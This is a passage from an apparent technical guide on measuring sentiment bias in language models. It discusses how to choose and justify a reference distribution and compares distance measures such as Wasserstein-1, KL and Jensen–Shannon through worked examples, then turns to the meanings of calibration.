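- "Summarise the history of [Denmark/Syria] since 2011."
- "Write a welcome card for a new colleague from [Denmark/Syria]."

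Syria's civil war began in 2011, so an accurate summary of Syria will be much grimmer than one of Denmark. A model could give both summaries the same sentiment only by leaving out the war or inventing misfortunes for Denmark, so a gap between them isn't evidence of bias. The model might still exaggerate the grimness, but comparing Syria with Denmark can't reveal that. The evaluator would need to check the claims or compare the summary with careful human accounts of the same events.

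Equal distributions are a defensible target for the welcome card prompt, because writing the card requires no facts about either country. If the Danish card is cheerful and the Syrian one subdued, the difference comes from the model's associations with Syria, since the prompt gives no other information about the colleague. A gentler card would apply a generalisation about a country to an individual, even if someone might defend it as tactful because a Syrian colleague is more likely to have lived through a war. This colleague may have left as a child, and may not want a card that alludes to the war.

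So the reply works in clear cases, but someone must decide which facts are relevant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why this is hard with two questions in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* Both ask whether there should be efforts to raise the representation of Black Americans, White Americans or neither group in an occupation. They count "neither" as correct for sewing machine operators, because representation is fairly balanced, and "Black Americans" as correct for postsecondary teachers, because Black Americans are underrepresented.

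The two questions are worded almost identically, so the factual difference between them can be seen only in labour statistics. The second answer also depends on the view that underrepresentation justifies a special effort, and a person could accept the statistics but reject that view. Deciding that a difference is relevant can therefore require a value judgement as well as data.

The same researchers had models first decide whether the context justified treating the groups differently, and then answer. This gave the best score for recognising justified differences in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. Evaluators can likewise sort the prompts by whether a relevant fact differs before looking at any scores, so that the scores don't influence the sorting. If two people sort independently, the prompts they disagree on can form a separate category.

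Many prompts in sentiment tests will fall into that category. "My friend is a baker, and we" does not specify whether the story should reflect how bakers live or treat all occupations alike. Wang and colleagues call tests of this type *correlation* tests, and consider them useful for finding issues to investigate but too underspecified to measure whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. GPT-2's distance of 0.13 between bakers and accountants seems to be a result of this kind. It shows that the model associates the two jobs with different tones, but calling the difference unfair requires further argument.

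### The missing-target problem

Zheng and colleagues' *Who Should Be Generated?* gives the most thorough account of what such an argument must contain. It measures demographic composition, not sentiment, and explicitly excludes the portrayal of groups named in the prompt.

They distinguish a *reference*, which records what some population looks like, from a *target*, which sets what the model's output ought to look like. They call any distribution used in a comparison a *comparator*, whatever its authority. The *missing-target problem* is that neither the outputs nor the available statistics determine which comparator, if any, should be the target. For example, women make up 33.0% of chief executives in the US workforce, but it doesn't follow that 33.0% of fictional chief executives ought to be women.

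To turn a reference into a target, they argue, an evaluator must make and defend four commitments:

1. **Object, use and unit.** The evaluator states what the outputs distribute, for what purpose, and what counts as one observation. Zheng and colleagues count invented characters, and ask who gets the chance to appear in a role in the society that the prompt names.
2. **Admissibility.** The evaluator identifies whose representation counts, and why. They choose the residents of the named place. They reject the current holders of the job, because matching them would commit the model to reproducing the results of unequal schooling, hiring and promotion. For a simulation of the workforce, they would accept the job holders.
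3. **Allocation.** The evaluator decides how to divide the weight. They give every resident equal weight, so each group's target is its share of the population.
4. **Operationalisation.** The evaluator picks the categories and the data source that turn the principle into numbers. They use census and survey figures.

If the evaluator can't defend one of these, there is no target, and the distance is only a description.

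Even with a target, a low score shows that a model is fair only if two assumptions hold. The first is that unfairness of composition is divergence from the fully justified target. The second is that the computed score is close to that divergence. This requires three approximations to be good enough, because the evaluator uses a finite sample in place of the model's true distribution, population data in place of the public whose representation counts, and a few targets in place of all those that someone might justify. More sampling improves only the first of these approximations.

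Zheng and colleagues applied the framework in a benchmark, *AP-Bench*. Six models wrote stories or character sketches about people in six roles, such as nurse and CEO, in 12 countries or regions. Half the prompts left out demographic attributes. The other half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without specifying which. Thirty samples for each combination produced 51,840 outputs.

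The main scores come from the prompts that asked for the attributes, because the models seldom mentioned most of them unless asked. Each score is a Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The divergence here runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. Against the population targets, the models scored from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Sampling noise can't explain scores this high, since a model that matched the targets exactly would almost always score below about 0.033.

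The researchers then replaced each population target with equal shares for every category, keeping the model outputs and everything else the same. In the United States, for example, the expected share for Christians fell from 64% to one seventh. The score for an individual cell (one attribute in one place, role and format) changed by between 0.279 and 0.355 on average, depending on the model. These are large changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

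The overall scores changed much less, falling by 0.04 to 0.07, because increases in some cells offset decreases in others. But Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Qwen3.7-Max as the model with the worst score. Depending on how much divergence one tolerates, 12.8% to 40.0% of the cells, by weight, switched between acceptable and unacceptable. Zheng and colleagues use equal shares to show how sensitive the verdict is to the reference distribution, and do not endorse them as a target.

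All the prompts were in English, and only one author checked the automatic labels, on a sample of 432 outputs. What a model writes when a prompt asks for a religion or an orientation may also differ from what it writes unprompted. These limits do not weaken the central point that changing the comparator can matter as much as changing the model.

### Which parts apply to sentiment

The distinction between a reference and a target carries over unchanged, as do the need to justify the choice of reference and the experiment of changing the comparator while holding the outputs fixed. When a tool lets users supply a baseline, as the bias-testing pipeline SAGED does with its baseline calibration, they still have to justify their choice.

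An evaluator who calls a sentiment gap unfair assumes that fair tone means matching the reference distribution, and that the measured distance is a good estimate of the mismatch. The evaluator also uses sentiment scores as a proxy for the tone that readers would perceive.

The population target does not carry over to sentiment. A census can count a country's residents by category, and giving each resident equal weight produces a share for each category. There is no comparable population of correct sentences about nurses, say 40% of them positive, for a model to match. An evaluator could count the positive sentences in a body of text, but the result would describe that text and its writers.

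When the reference distribution pools several groups, the evaluator again has to decide how to weight them. Neither equal weighting nor weighting by population is neutral, so the evaluator has to state which one the purpose of the evaluation requires.

Parity between groups requires fewer assumptions than a population target because it needs no outside data. The argument for it is that the named attribute gives no reason for a different tone in the task, which may be true for welcome cards but not for histories.

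### Why equal shares of sentiment classes are a weak default

When no statistics exist, one option is to aim for a third each of positive, neutral and negative text. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* for text about 39 US and UK occupations. They had census data for gender, so they could also aim for realistic shares there, but they used only equal shares for sentiment because they had "no real-world stats". Their goal was to control a model's output, and any clear target is enough to test control. Equal thirds have several weaknesses as a standard of fairness, however.

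The result depends on where the evaluator sets the cut-offs between classes. Suppose a third of a model's texts score 0.35, a third score 0.50 and a third score 0.65. If neutral means 0.40 to 0.60, the model meets the target perfectly. If neutral means 0.25 to 0.75, the cut-offs Dhamala and colleagues used for BOLD, converted to this scale, then all the texts are neutral and the model gets the worst possible score. Dhamala and colleagues set their cut-offs with the help of some texts of known sentiment, so another evaluator with other texts could reasonably set different ones.

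The number of classes also matters. If the evaluator splits "positive" into "mildly positive" and "very positive", equal shares require half of all texts to be positive instead of a third, even though the model and the groups haven't changed. Zheng and colleagues make the same objection to equal shares for demographic categories. An evaluator can use population counts as the reference for those categories, but sentiment classes have no population to count.

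Distance from equal thirds is also different from a gap between groups. Jiang and colleagues report the *proportion error*, the mean absolute difference between the model's share of each class and the target share. With three classes and a target of equal thirds, its maximum is 0.44, which occurs when every text falls into one class. A model that wrote only positive text about all 39 occupations would get this worst score even though it treated every occupation alike. Before any training, the four models in the study scored between 0.159 and 0.405, but those scores alone don't show whether any occupation fared worse than another.

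Finally, the target itself is odd because it requires a third of all texts about nurses to be negative, and few people who ask for a story about a nurse would want that. An evaluator who prefers this target has to justify the choice.

Using wholly neutral text as the target has similar problems, and evaluators can do this without stating it. *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for reducing compliance risks in model training, scores sentiment on BOLD from −1 to 1 and treats scores closer to zero as better. A model that writes warmly about every group therefore rates worse than one that writes neutrally about every group.

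### Stating and defending a reference

An evaluator can make the choice open to challenge by working through these steps before computing a distance:

1. State the task, the intended users and what counts as one observation, such as a whole letter or a single sentence.
2. Sort the prompts by whether a relevant fact differs between the groups, without looking at the scores. Report the doubtful ones separately.
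3. Name a reference for each kind of prompt, and say whether it is a target or only a description. Another group's distribution suits prompts where no relevant fact differs. Human text may suit factual prompts, if the genre matches.
4. For a target, write down why the model ought to match it. For the welcome cards, the reason could be that a colleague's nationality is no ground for a colder welcome. If nobody can supply a reason, report the distance without a verdict on fairness.
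5. Record how the reference was made: the source and date of any human text, the number of texts for each group, the weights in a pool and the cut-offs between classes. Use the same scorer for the reference and the model's output.
6. Repeat the calculation with at least one other plausible reference, keeping the outputs and scores fixed. Report the changes for each group and prompt as well as the average, because changes in opposite directions can cancel.

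## Computing the distance between sentiment distributions

An evaluator uses a formula to reduce the difference between a sentiment distribution and a reference to one number. The choice of formula and of what to compare can determine whether a debiasing method appears to have worked. In the invented example below, a scorer classifies texts as negative, neutral or positive, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

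| Distribution | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, the reference | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A, texts about group A before debiasing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B, texts about group B before debiasing | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C, texts about either group after debiasing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

After debiasing, the model produces the same sentiment distribution for both groups, but that distribution is further from the reference R than before. Neutral texts now make up 80% of its output, twice their share in R.

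### Wasserstein-1 distance

Let F(t) be the share of texts in one distribution that score t or less, and G(t) the same share in the other. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

With classes at 0, 0.5 and 1, the area consists of two rectangles, each 0.5 wide:

W₁ = 0.5 × |F(0) − G(0)| + 0.5 × |F(0.5) − G(0.5)|

The share of negative texts is 0.20 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The share of negative and neutral texts together is 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B. Both rectangles are therefore 0.20 high, and the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

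If both groups have the same number of texts, an evaluator can get the same answer by sorting both lists of scores, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. Ten texts about group A would score 0 twice, 0.5 three times and 1 five times. Ten about group B would score 0 four times, 0.5 three times and 1 three times. Four of the ten pairs differ, each by 0.5, so the average is again 0.20.

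The proof that this distance equals the average gap in positive rates over all thresholds compares the cost of moving probability along the scale with the amount that has to cross each threshold:

1. At a threshold t, the positive rates are 1 − F(t) and 1 − G(t), so the gap between them is |F(t) − G(t)|. Any plan for turning one distribution into the other must carry at least that much probability across t.
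2. Moving probability from score x to score y carries it across every threshold between them, a stretch of length |x − y|. The cost of a plan (amount times distance) is therefore the amount that crosses t, integrated over all t. So no plan can cost less than the area between the curves.
3. Pairing the scores in sorted order achieves this minimum. If one text moved up across t while another moved down across it, the two would swap places, which a sorted pairing never allows. All movement across t therefore goes the same way, and the amount is exactly |F(t) − G(t)|.

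The scale has length 1, so the area is also the average gap for a threshold drawn at random from 0 to 1. In the example, 80% of the texts about A and 60% of those about B count as positive when the threshold is below 0.5. The rates are 50% and 30% from 0.5 up to 1, so the gap is 20 percentage points at every threshold.

On a longer scale, the distance has to be divided by the scale's length to give the average gap. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* counts steps between five answer options, divides by four and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means a closer match. By the same convention, A and B would score 0.80, with the distance divided by two because there are three classes.

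Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer "How important is God in your life?" as members of particular demographic groups, then compared the answers with survey data. They divided the distance between the two distributions by nine because the answer scale runs from 1 to 10. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, one model answered 5 about 90% of the time, while the men's own answers were widely spread, with 37% at 10. The normalised distance was 0.365.

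### Huang and colleagues' two scores

Huang and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment if the Wasserstein-1 distance stays below a chosen tolerance, ε, whenever one group word replaces another. What they report, however, are two averages. The individual fairness score for M templates and K groups is

I.F. = average of W₁(Pₘₐ, Pₘᵦ) over all templates m and all pairs of groups a and b

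where Pₘₐ is the sentiment distribution for template m filled with group a. There are M × K(K − 1)/2 distances to average. The group fairness score is

G.F. = average of W₁(Pₐ, P\*) over all groups a

where Pₐ pools the texts about group a from every template, and P\* pools the texts about all groups. For first names, the 17 female names form one group and the 17 male names the other.

If A and B came from a single template, with the same number of texts for each, the individual score would be 0.20. The group score would be 0.10, because each group is half of the pool. Both scores fall to 0 after debiasing.

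The average distance can also be below ε when the distances for some pairs are above it, so a developer who claims that a model meets the tolerance should report the largest distance too.

In 2021, DeepMind used the group score to compare language models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. It sampled 100 texts per prompt instead of 1,000 and wrote more templates, because trends could differ between templates.

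### Strict and weak parity in LangFair

Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, defines two related metrics, which the LangFair package implements. *Strict counterfactual sentiment parity* is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the scores of two lists of texts, one for each group. *Weak counterfactual sentiment parity* uses a single threshold, τ:

weak parity = |share of list 1 scoring above τ − share of list 2 scoring above τ|

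Despite their names, weak and strict parity both measure a difference between groups, so 0 is the best result on each. With τ at 0.5, A and B get 0.20 on both metrics, but the two scores can also differ. In the earlier example, where two groups have equal positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, weak parity at 0.5 is 0 and strict parity is 0.30.

"Strict" refers to thresholds, and the metric does not test individual fairness. Bouchard draws prompts from the application under test, makes a counterfactual pair from each, and collects the answers in two lists. The distance between the lists does not depend on which answers belong to the same pair, so opposite sentiment gaps on different prompts can cancel. Testing individual fairness requires a separate distance for each prompt.

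The default settings also affect what the number means. CVS Health's documentation page *langfair.metrics.counterfactual.metrics.sentimentbias.SentimentBias* lists VADER as the default scorer and negative sentiment as the default target. A score for negativity alone may not separate neutral texts from positive ones. If every text about one group were neutral and every text about the other were positive, neither list would contain negativity and the result could be 0, whereas the distance on the scale used here would be 0.5. Evaluators who want to detect such differences should also run the metric for positive sentiment or supply their own scorer.

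### Total variation and proportion error

Total variation compares the share of each class directly. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of class k in the two distributions,

TV = ½ × Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The total variation distance between two sentiment distributions is the smallest share of texts that would have to change class to make the distributions match. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their class shares. For C and R, these differences are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30, so the total variation distance is 0.40.

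The proportion error, which Jiang, Keleg and colleagues used for text about occupations, averages the same differences over K classes:

proportion error = (1/K) × Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| = 2 × TV / K

For C and R, the proportion error is 0.80 / 3 = 0.267. Adding an empty fourth class, such as "mixed", would raise K to 4 and lower the error to 0.20. Proportion errors are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of classes.

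Both measures suit classes that have no order. Bouchard, for example, uses total variation in a stereotype metric where the classes are groups of people. The metric measures how often a stereotyped word appears alongside the words for each group.

### KL divergence in both directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

For each class, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more common the class is in P than in Q, then averages these logarithms using P's shares as weights. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the *nat*. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. For the debiased model and the reference,

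KL(C‖R) = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.40) = 0.347

Before debiasing, the same calculation gives 0.025 for group A and 0.105 for group B.

Swapping P and Q changes the result because it changes the weights. If the model's distribution comes first, the penalty is largest when the model often generates a class of text that is rare in the reference. If the reference comes first, the penalty is largest when the model rarely generates a class that is common in the reference.

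The direction can even change which of two models looks better. Suppose we compare two models with R. Model A almost never writes negatively, with shares of (0.01, 0.49, 0.50), and model B writes negatively half the time, with shares of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). With the model first, the divergences are 0.181 for A and 0.223 for B, so A looks better. With the reference first, they are 0.429 for A and 0.193 for B, so B looks better.

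KL is also hard to read as an amount of bias because, when differences are small, it grows roughly with the square of the difference. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), which measures stereotypes, gives the example of a model that should choose equally often between two attributes but splits them 45–55. Its score is only 0.007 bits. A 40–60 split, which is twice as far from even, would score 0.029 bits, about four times as much. So a debiasing method that reduces KL by 75% may only have halved the differences in shares. For this reason, *The Missing Minimal Pair* recommends its score as a standard scale for comparisons rather than for judging individual stereotypes.

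### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q is the same in either order. It is always finite because M, the average of P and Q, includes every class that occurs in either distribution. Its maximum is ln 2 (0.693), or 1 with base-2 logarithms, and it reaches this when the distributions have no class in common. Some software returns the square root instead, which would change the value between A and B from 0.030 to 0.172.

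*DiSCo* (2026), which measures cultural preferences in language models, prefers Jensen–Shannon divergence to KL divergence because KL is asymmetric and fails when a probability is zero. It also prefers Jensen–Shannon to total variation, on the grounds that Jensen–Shannon is more sensitive to differences across the whole distribution. More precisely, Jensen–Shannon responds more strongly than total variation when a rare or empty class gains texts.

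Suppose a reference contains half neutral texts, half positive texts and no negative ones. Compared with the reference, one model produces 10 percentage points more positive texts and 10 fewer neutral ones. Another produces 10% negative texts and 10 percentage points fewer positive ones. Total variation is 0.10 for both models, but Jensen–Shannon is 0.005 for the first and 0.037 for the second. Jensen–Shannon's greater sensitivity to a class missing from the reference is useful if any hostile text would be serious, but a nuisance if the new class consists of a few classification errors.

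### The worked example under every measure

| Measure | A and B | A and R | B and R | C and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Proportion error | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| KL, first-named distribution first | 0.117 | 0.025 | 0.105 | 0.347 |
| KL, second-named distribution first | 0.124 | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.416 |
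| Jensen–Shannon | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.091 |

After debiasing, every measure of the gap between the groups is 0, but on every measure the output is further from R than either group's output was before. A paper needs to report both numbers, because the gap alone would suggest that debiasing succeeded completely and the distance to R alone would suggest that it failed. Whether the shift to neutral text is itself unfair is a separate question.

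How far the model appears to have moved from R depends on the measure. Averaged over the two groups, Wasserstein-1 doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, while KL divergence, with the model's distribution as the first argument, rises more than fivefold, from 0.065 to 0.347. Both calculations use the same texts, so percentage changes in different measures can't be compared.

### When the order of the classes matters

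Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon do not use the order of negative, neutral and positive. For example, if the reference has equal thirds, a model with negative, neutral and positive shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) writes too many negative texts, while one with shares of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) writes too many neutral ones. Both models have a KL of 0.069 and a total variation of 0.167, because the formulas handle each class separately and the reference gives every class the same share.

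The Wasserstein-1 distance from the reference is 0.150 for the first model and 0.083 for the second. To match the reference, some of the first model's surplus negative texts would have to move across the whole scale to positive. The second model's surplus is in the middle, so no text has to move more than half the scale.

Both *LLM-as-a-Demographic* and Czolgowski and Iyasele give this reason for using Wasserstein-1 on ordered answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that KL and Jensen–Shannon treat a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" like a shift from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

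Wasserstein-1 requires a number for each class, and the choice of numbers is partly a convention. Placing neutral at 0.5 assumes that a neutral text is equally far from a negative one and a positive one. If neutral were placed at 0.3 instead, the distance between C and R would rise from 0.20 to 0.24. An evaluator who has only class labels should check whether the conclusion holds for other plausible values.

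### What a gap in means leaves out

The gap between two mean scores is never larger than the Wasserstein-1 distance. The gap equals the distance if one distribution has at least as high a positive rate as the other at every threshold. This is true of A and B, whose means are 0.65 and 0.45, so the gap and the distance are both 0.20. For C and R, the means differ by 0.10 but the distance is 0.20. C has fewer negative texts than R and fewer positive ones, and these differences partly cancel in the mean.

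Differences between two sentiment distributions can cancel completely in the mean. If one group gets only neutral texts and the other gets equal numbers of negative and positive ones, the means are equal, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.5. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are at their maximum because the two distributions have no class in common.

Scores built from deviations around a mean have related problems. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, define a score called *sentiment neutrality*. They took 200 sentence openings about "he" or "she" and rewrote each with 11 sets of pronouns, including "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe". A classifier then scored one continuation of each version. With N openings and G sets of pronouns,

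sentiment neutrality = 1 − (1/N) × Σₙ [(1/G) × Σ₉ |sₙ₉ − s̄ₙ|]

where sₙ₉ is the score for opening n with the g-th set of pronouns (written as a subscript 9), and s̄ₙ is the average over all pronouns for that opening. A result of 1 means that changing the pronoun never changed the score.

With one text per opening and pronoun, this score can't separate a difference between pronouns from the ordinary variation in a model's output. For example, with just two pronouns, texts about "he" might always score 0.5 while texts about "xe" score 0 or 1 with equal probability. Alternatively, texts about both pronouns might score 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. Sentiment neutrality averages 0.75 in both cases, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between the pronouns' underlying distributions is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

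Averaging many texts for each opening and pronoun before computing the deviations would remove most of the random variation. It would also make the score a comparison of means, and the score would be a perfect 1 in both cases. To detect the difference, an evaluator has to keep all the texts and compare their distributions.

Averaging over 11 pronouns can also hide a very low score for one of them. If texts score 0.60 with ten of the pronouns and 0.05 with the eleventh, sentiment neutrality is still 0.91. The average deviation of 11 scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.496, so the lowest possible neutrality is about 0.50. A result of 0.91 is therefore less reassuring than it would be on the 0 to 1 range that Shan and colleagues describe.

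Finally, they describe the classifier's output as the degree of the sentiment. If that means the strength of whichever sentiment the classifier detects, a very positive text and a very negative one could get the same score. Anyone reusing the metric should first convert the output to a scale from negative to positive.

### Empty classes, smoothing and bins

KL(P‖Q) is infinite if a class occurs in P but never in Q. This can easily happen by chance. If 3% of a model's texts are negative, about one in twenty samples of 100 texts will contain no negative text.

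Suppose such a sample has 90 neutral and 10 positive texts. The KL divergence is 0.591 with the model's distribution as the first argument and R as the second. It is infinite in the reverse order, because a fifth of the texts in R are negative and none in the sample are. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.25 in either order.

The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to the count of every class so that none is empty. The result then depends on the constant. Adding 1 to each count in the sample gives a divergence of 0.82 with R first, while adding 0.01 gives 1.75. An evaluator who smooths should choose the constant before seeing the scores, report it, and use it for both the original and the debiased model.

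*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance to measure gender bias in classifiers trained to identify a person's occupation from a biography. Two of its three bias measures use KL. The third compares the true occupations of people to whom the classifier gave the same label. It uses Wasserstein distance because some classes were missing, which would have made KL unbounded.

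That solved the problem of empty classes, but occupations have no natural order, and Wasserstein distance still requires a defined distance between classes such as teacher and surgeon. Total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence would have remained finite without such a distance. Sentiment does have a natural order, which is a reason to prefer Wasserstein-1 even when no class is empty.

Measures based on class shares also require the evaluator to divide continuous scores into bins. Suppose every text about one group scores 0.49 and every text about another scores 0.51. With a boundary at 0.50, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. With a single neutral bin from 0.40 to 0.60, both are 0, and they would still be 0 if the scores were 0.41 and 0.59. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but more of them will be empty.

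Wasserstein-1 can use the raw scores, and the distance is then 0.02 for the first pair of groups and 0.18 for the second. An evaluator who has raw scores should therefore not convert them to 0, 0.5 and 1 before computing the distance. With class boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75, texts that score 0.24 and 0.26 would end up half the scale apart.

### Why published bias scores are hard to compare

Papers on bias use several of these formulas under similar names, often for stereotypes or demographic shares rather than sentiment. Some put the model's distribution first in KL, and others put the reference first:

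- *The Missing Minimal Pair* puts the model first, averages over groups and reports bits.
- Shrestha and Srinivasan put the desired distribution first, then halve the sum because they average over men and women.
- Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues (2025), in *IndiCASA*, a study of stereotypes in India, put the model first in an appendix. Their main score is 100 times the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences and an even split.

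Other papers use Jensen–Shannon divergence, again for different comparisons. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of models that match images with text, measures the divergence from equal shares of each demographic group. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a version that compares the distribution for female words with the one for male words. In the worked example, comparing the female and male distributions after debiasing would give a score of 0, while comparing the output with R would give 0.091.

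The table shows how much the scores can differ for one hypothetical result, in which a model splits two classes 90 to 10 when the target is an even split. Scores in nats are calculated with natural logarithms.

| Convention | Score for a 90–10 split |
|---|---|
| KL, model first, in bits (*The Missing Minimal Pair*) | 0.531 |
| KL, model first, in nats (Santhosh G S and colleagues, appendix) | 0.368 |
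| KL, target first, halved, in nats (Shrestha and Srinivasan) | 0.255 |
| Jensen–Shannon, in nats (*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*) | 0.102 |
| Sum of absolute differences × 100 (Santhosh G S and colleagues, main score) | 80 |

A high score can mean a larger distance or a closer match, depending on the metric. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) rescales KL divergence to run from 0 to 1, with higher values for a closer match to the reference. The maximum unscaled KL divergence also depends on the number of classes. When the model's distribution is the first argument and the reference is uniform, the maximum is ln K for K classes, which is 0.693 for two classes and 1.099 for three.

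Changing the measure may affect the ranking of models within one study less than it affects the numbers. In *DiSCo*, KL from equal shares and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, ranked six models in the same order. But all six had the same reference and classes. To compare results across studies, an evaluator should recompute them from the class shares or, ideally, the individual scores, if the papers publish them.

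### Which measure to use

Wasserstein-1 is usually the best main measure for sentiment scores. It takes the order of the scores into account, needs no bins, stays finite, and can be read as the average gap in positive rates across thresholds. The other measures are suited to narrower questions. With finite samples, all of these measures, including Wasserstein-1, tend to be above 0 even when the underlying distributions are identical, so the number of texts should be the same before and after debiasing.

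| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the group word change the tone after the same prompt? | Wasserstein-1 for each prompt, averaged as the individual fairness score | Report the largest distance too |
| Does the tone differ between groups over all prompts? | Wasserstein-1 between groups, or the group fairness score | Opposite gaps on different prompts can cancel |
| Are the groups equal at a threshold that matters in use, such as a filter's cut-off? | Weak parity at that threshold | Gaps at other thresholds do not count |
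| How far is the output from a reference for sentiment? | Wasserstein-1 to the reference | With class labels only, the result depends on the numbers given to the classes |
| What share of outputs is in the wrong class, when the classes have no order? | Total variation | Proportion error also depends on the number of classes |
| Has a rare or previously empty class appeared? | Jensen–Shannon | State the base of the logarithm and whether the software takes a square root |
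| Does the model often write what is rare in the reference? | KL with the model first | Infinite if the model writes a class that the reference lacks |
| Does the model leave out what is common in the reference? | KL with the reference first | Infinite if the model never writes one of the reference's classes |
| Which group gets the warmer text? | Signed difference in means, next to a distance | Can be 0 when the distributions differ |

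## Calibration error and its three meanings

Distances between sentiment distributions take the scorer's numbers at face value. Whether those numbers are reliable is a question of calibration, but papers on bias use that word for three different things:

- the gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy, which an evaluator can measure for each group
- the gap between the shares of negative, neutral and positive text that a model writes and the shares it was meant to write
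- the subtraction of a baseline text's score from the score of the model's text

A good result on one says little about the others, so a paper that reports "calibrated" sentiment needs to say which it means.

### Calibration to a target

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues use "calibration" in the target sense when they call part of their training method steering-token calibration. They measure the remaining gap with the proportion error. Computing this error requires a target and a scorer but no true labels, so the scorer's mistakes affect the result. If the target is one-third negative texts and the scorer labels a third of the texts negative, but half of those are really neutral, the model appears to meet the target for negative text when only a sixth of its texts are negative.

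### Subtracting a baseline in SAGED

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SAGED*, describe a pipeline that turns existing sentences into prompts and scores a model's answers. The original sentence serves as the baseline for the answer:

calibrated score = score of the answer − score of the baseline

The subtraction is meant to offset two distortions. A group's name may change the sentiment score, and a question with a negative tone may lead the model to give a more negative answer.

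The effect of subtracting a baseline sentiment score depends on the baseline. If the baselines are identical except for the name, subtracting them corrects for the scorer's reaction to the name. If they are Wikipedia sentences about each country, the subtraction also removes differences in how Wikipedia describes the countries, which in effect makes Wikipedia the target distribution. Suppose a model's answers average 0.70 for Canada and 0.50 for Russia, and the Wikipedia baselines average 0.65 and 0.45. Both calibrated averages are 0.05, so the gap disappears from the results, but anyone reading the answers would still see it.

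Guan and colleagues tested countries using baselines that differed only in the country's name. GPT-4o wrote two articles about an invented country, IdeaCoun. The researchers drew 75 questions from the articles and asked each one about IdeaCoun and 20 members of the G20. Four small models from 2024 answered all 1,575 resulting questions.

| | Gemma2-9B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
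| Widest gap between country averages, raw | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Widest gap, calibrated | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Lowest impact ratio, raw | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Lowest impact ratio, calibrated | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

To calculate the impact ratio, Guan and colleagues find the share of each country's answers that score at or above the overall average, then divide the lowest share by the highest. They borrow their threshold of 0.8 from US hiring guidelines, which treat a lower ratio as a sign of discrimination. Russia and Saudi Arabia had some of the lowest scores in all four models. Qwen2 was the only model with above-average sentiment for China.

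Calibration changed little because the baselines' own averages differed by at most 0.02 between countries. It did move Mistral from 0.81 to 0.78, and so from passing to failing, but neither number is good evidence of whether Mistral is biased. With 21 names and 75 answers for each, the ratio would typically be about 0.64 if every answer had an independent, even chance of beating the average. The chance variation is probably smaller than that because every country got the same questions, but a ratio near 0.8 across so many groups still doesn't establish bias. The wide gaps for Gemma2 and Llama3.1 are stronger evidence.

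A second experiment tested whether the subtraction offsets the tone of the question. Guan and colleagues had Llama 3 answer questions taken from invented reports on a bad, an acceptable and an excellent stock, varying the company names. The averages were 0.48, 0.64 and 0.76 before calibration and 0.17, 0.03 and 0.04 after. The widest gap halved, which the researchers count as a success, but the questions about the bad stock now appeared to draw the most positive answers. Subtraction relies on the tone of an answer changing by the same amount as the tone of its baseline. Here the baselines varied more than the answers did, so the method overcorrected.

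### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a classifier's confidence can be trusted. For a scorer that chooses between "positive" and "negative", confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. The evaluator collects texts with known labels, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

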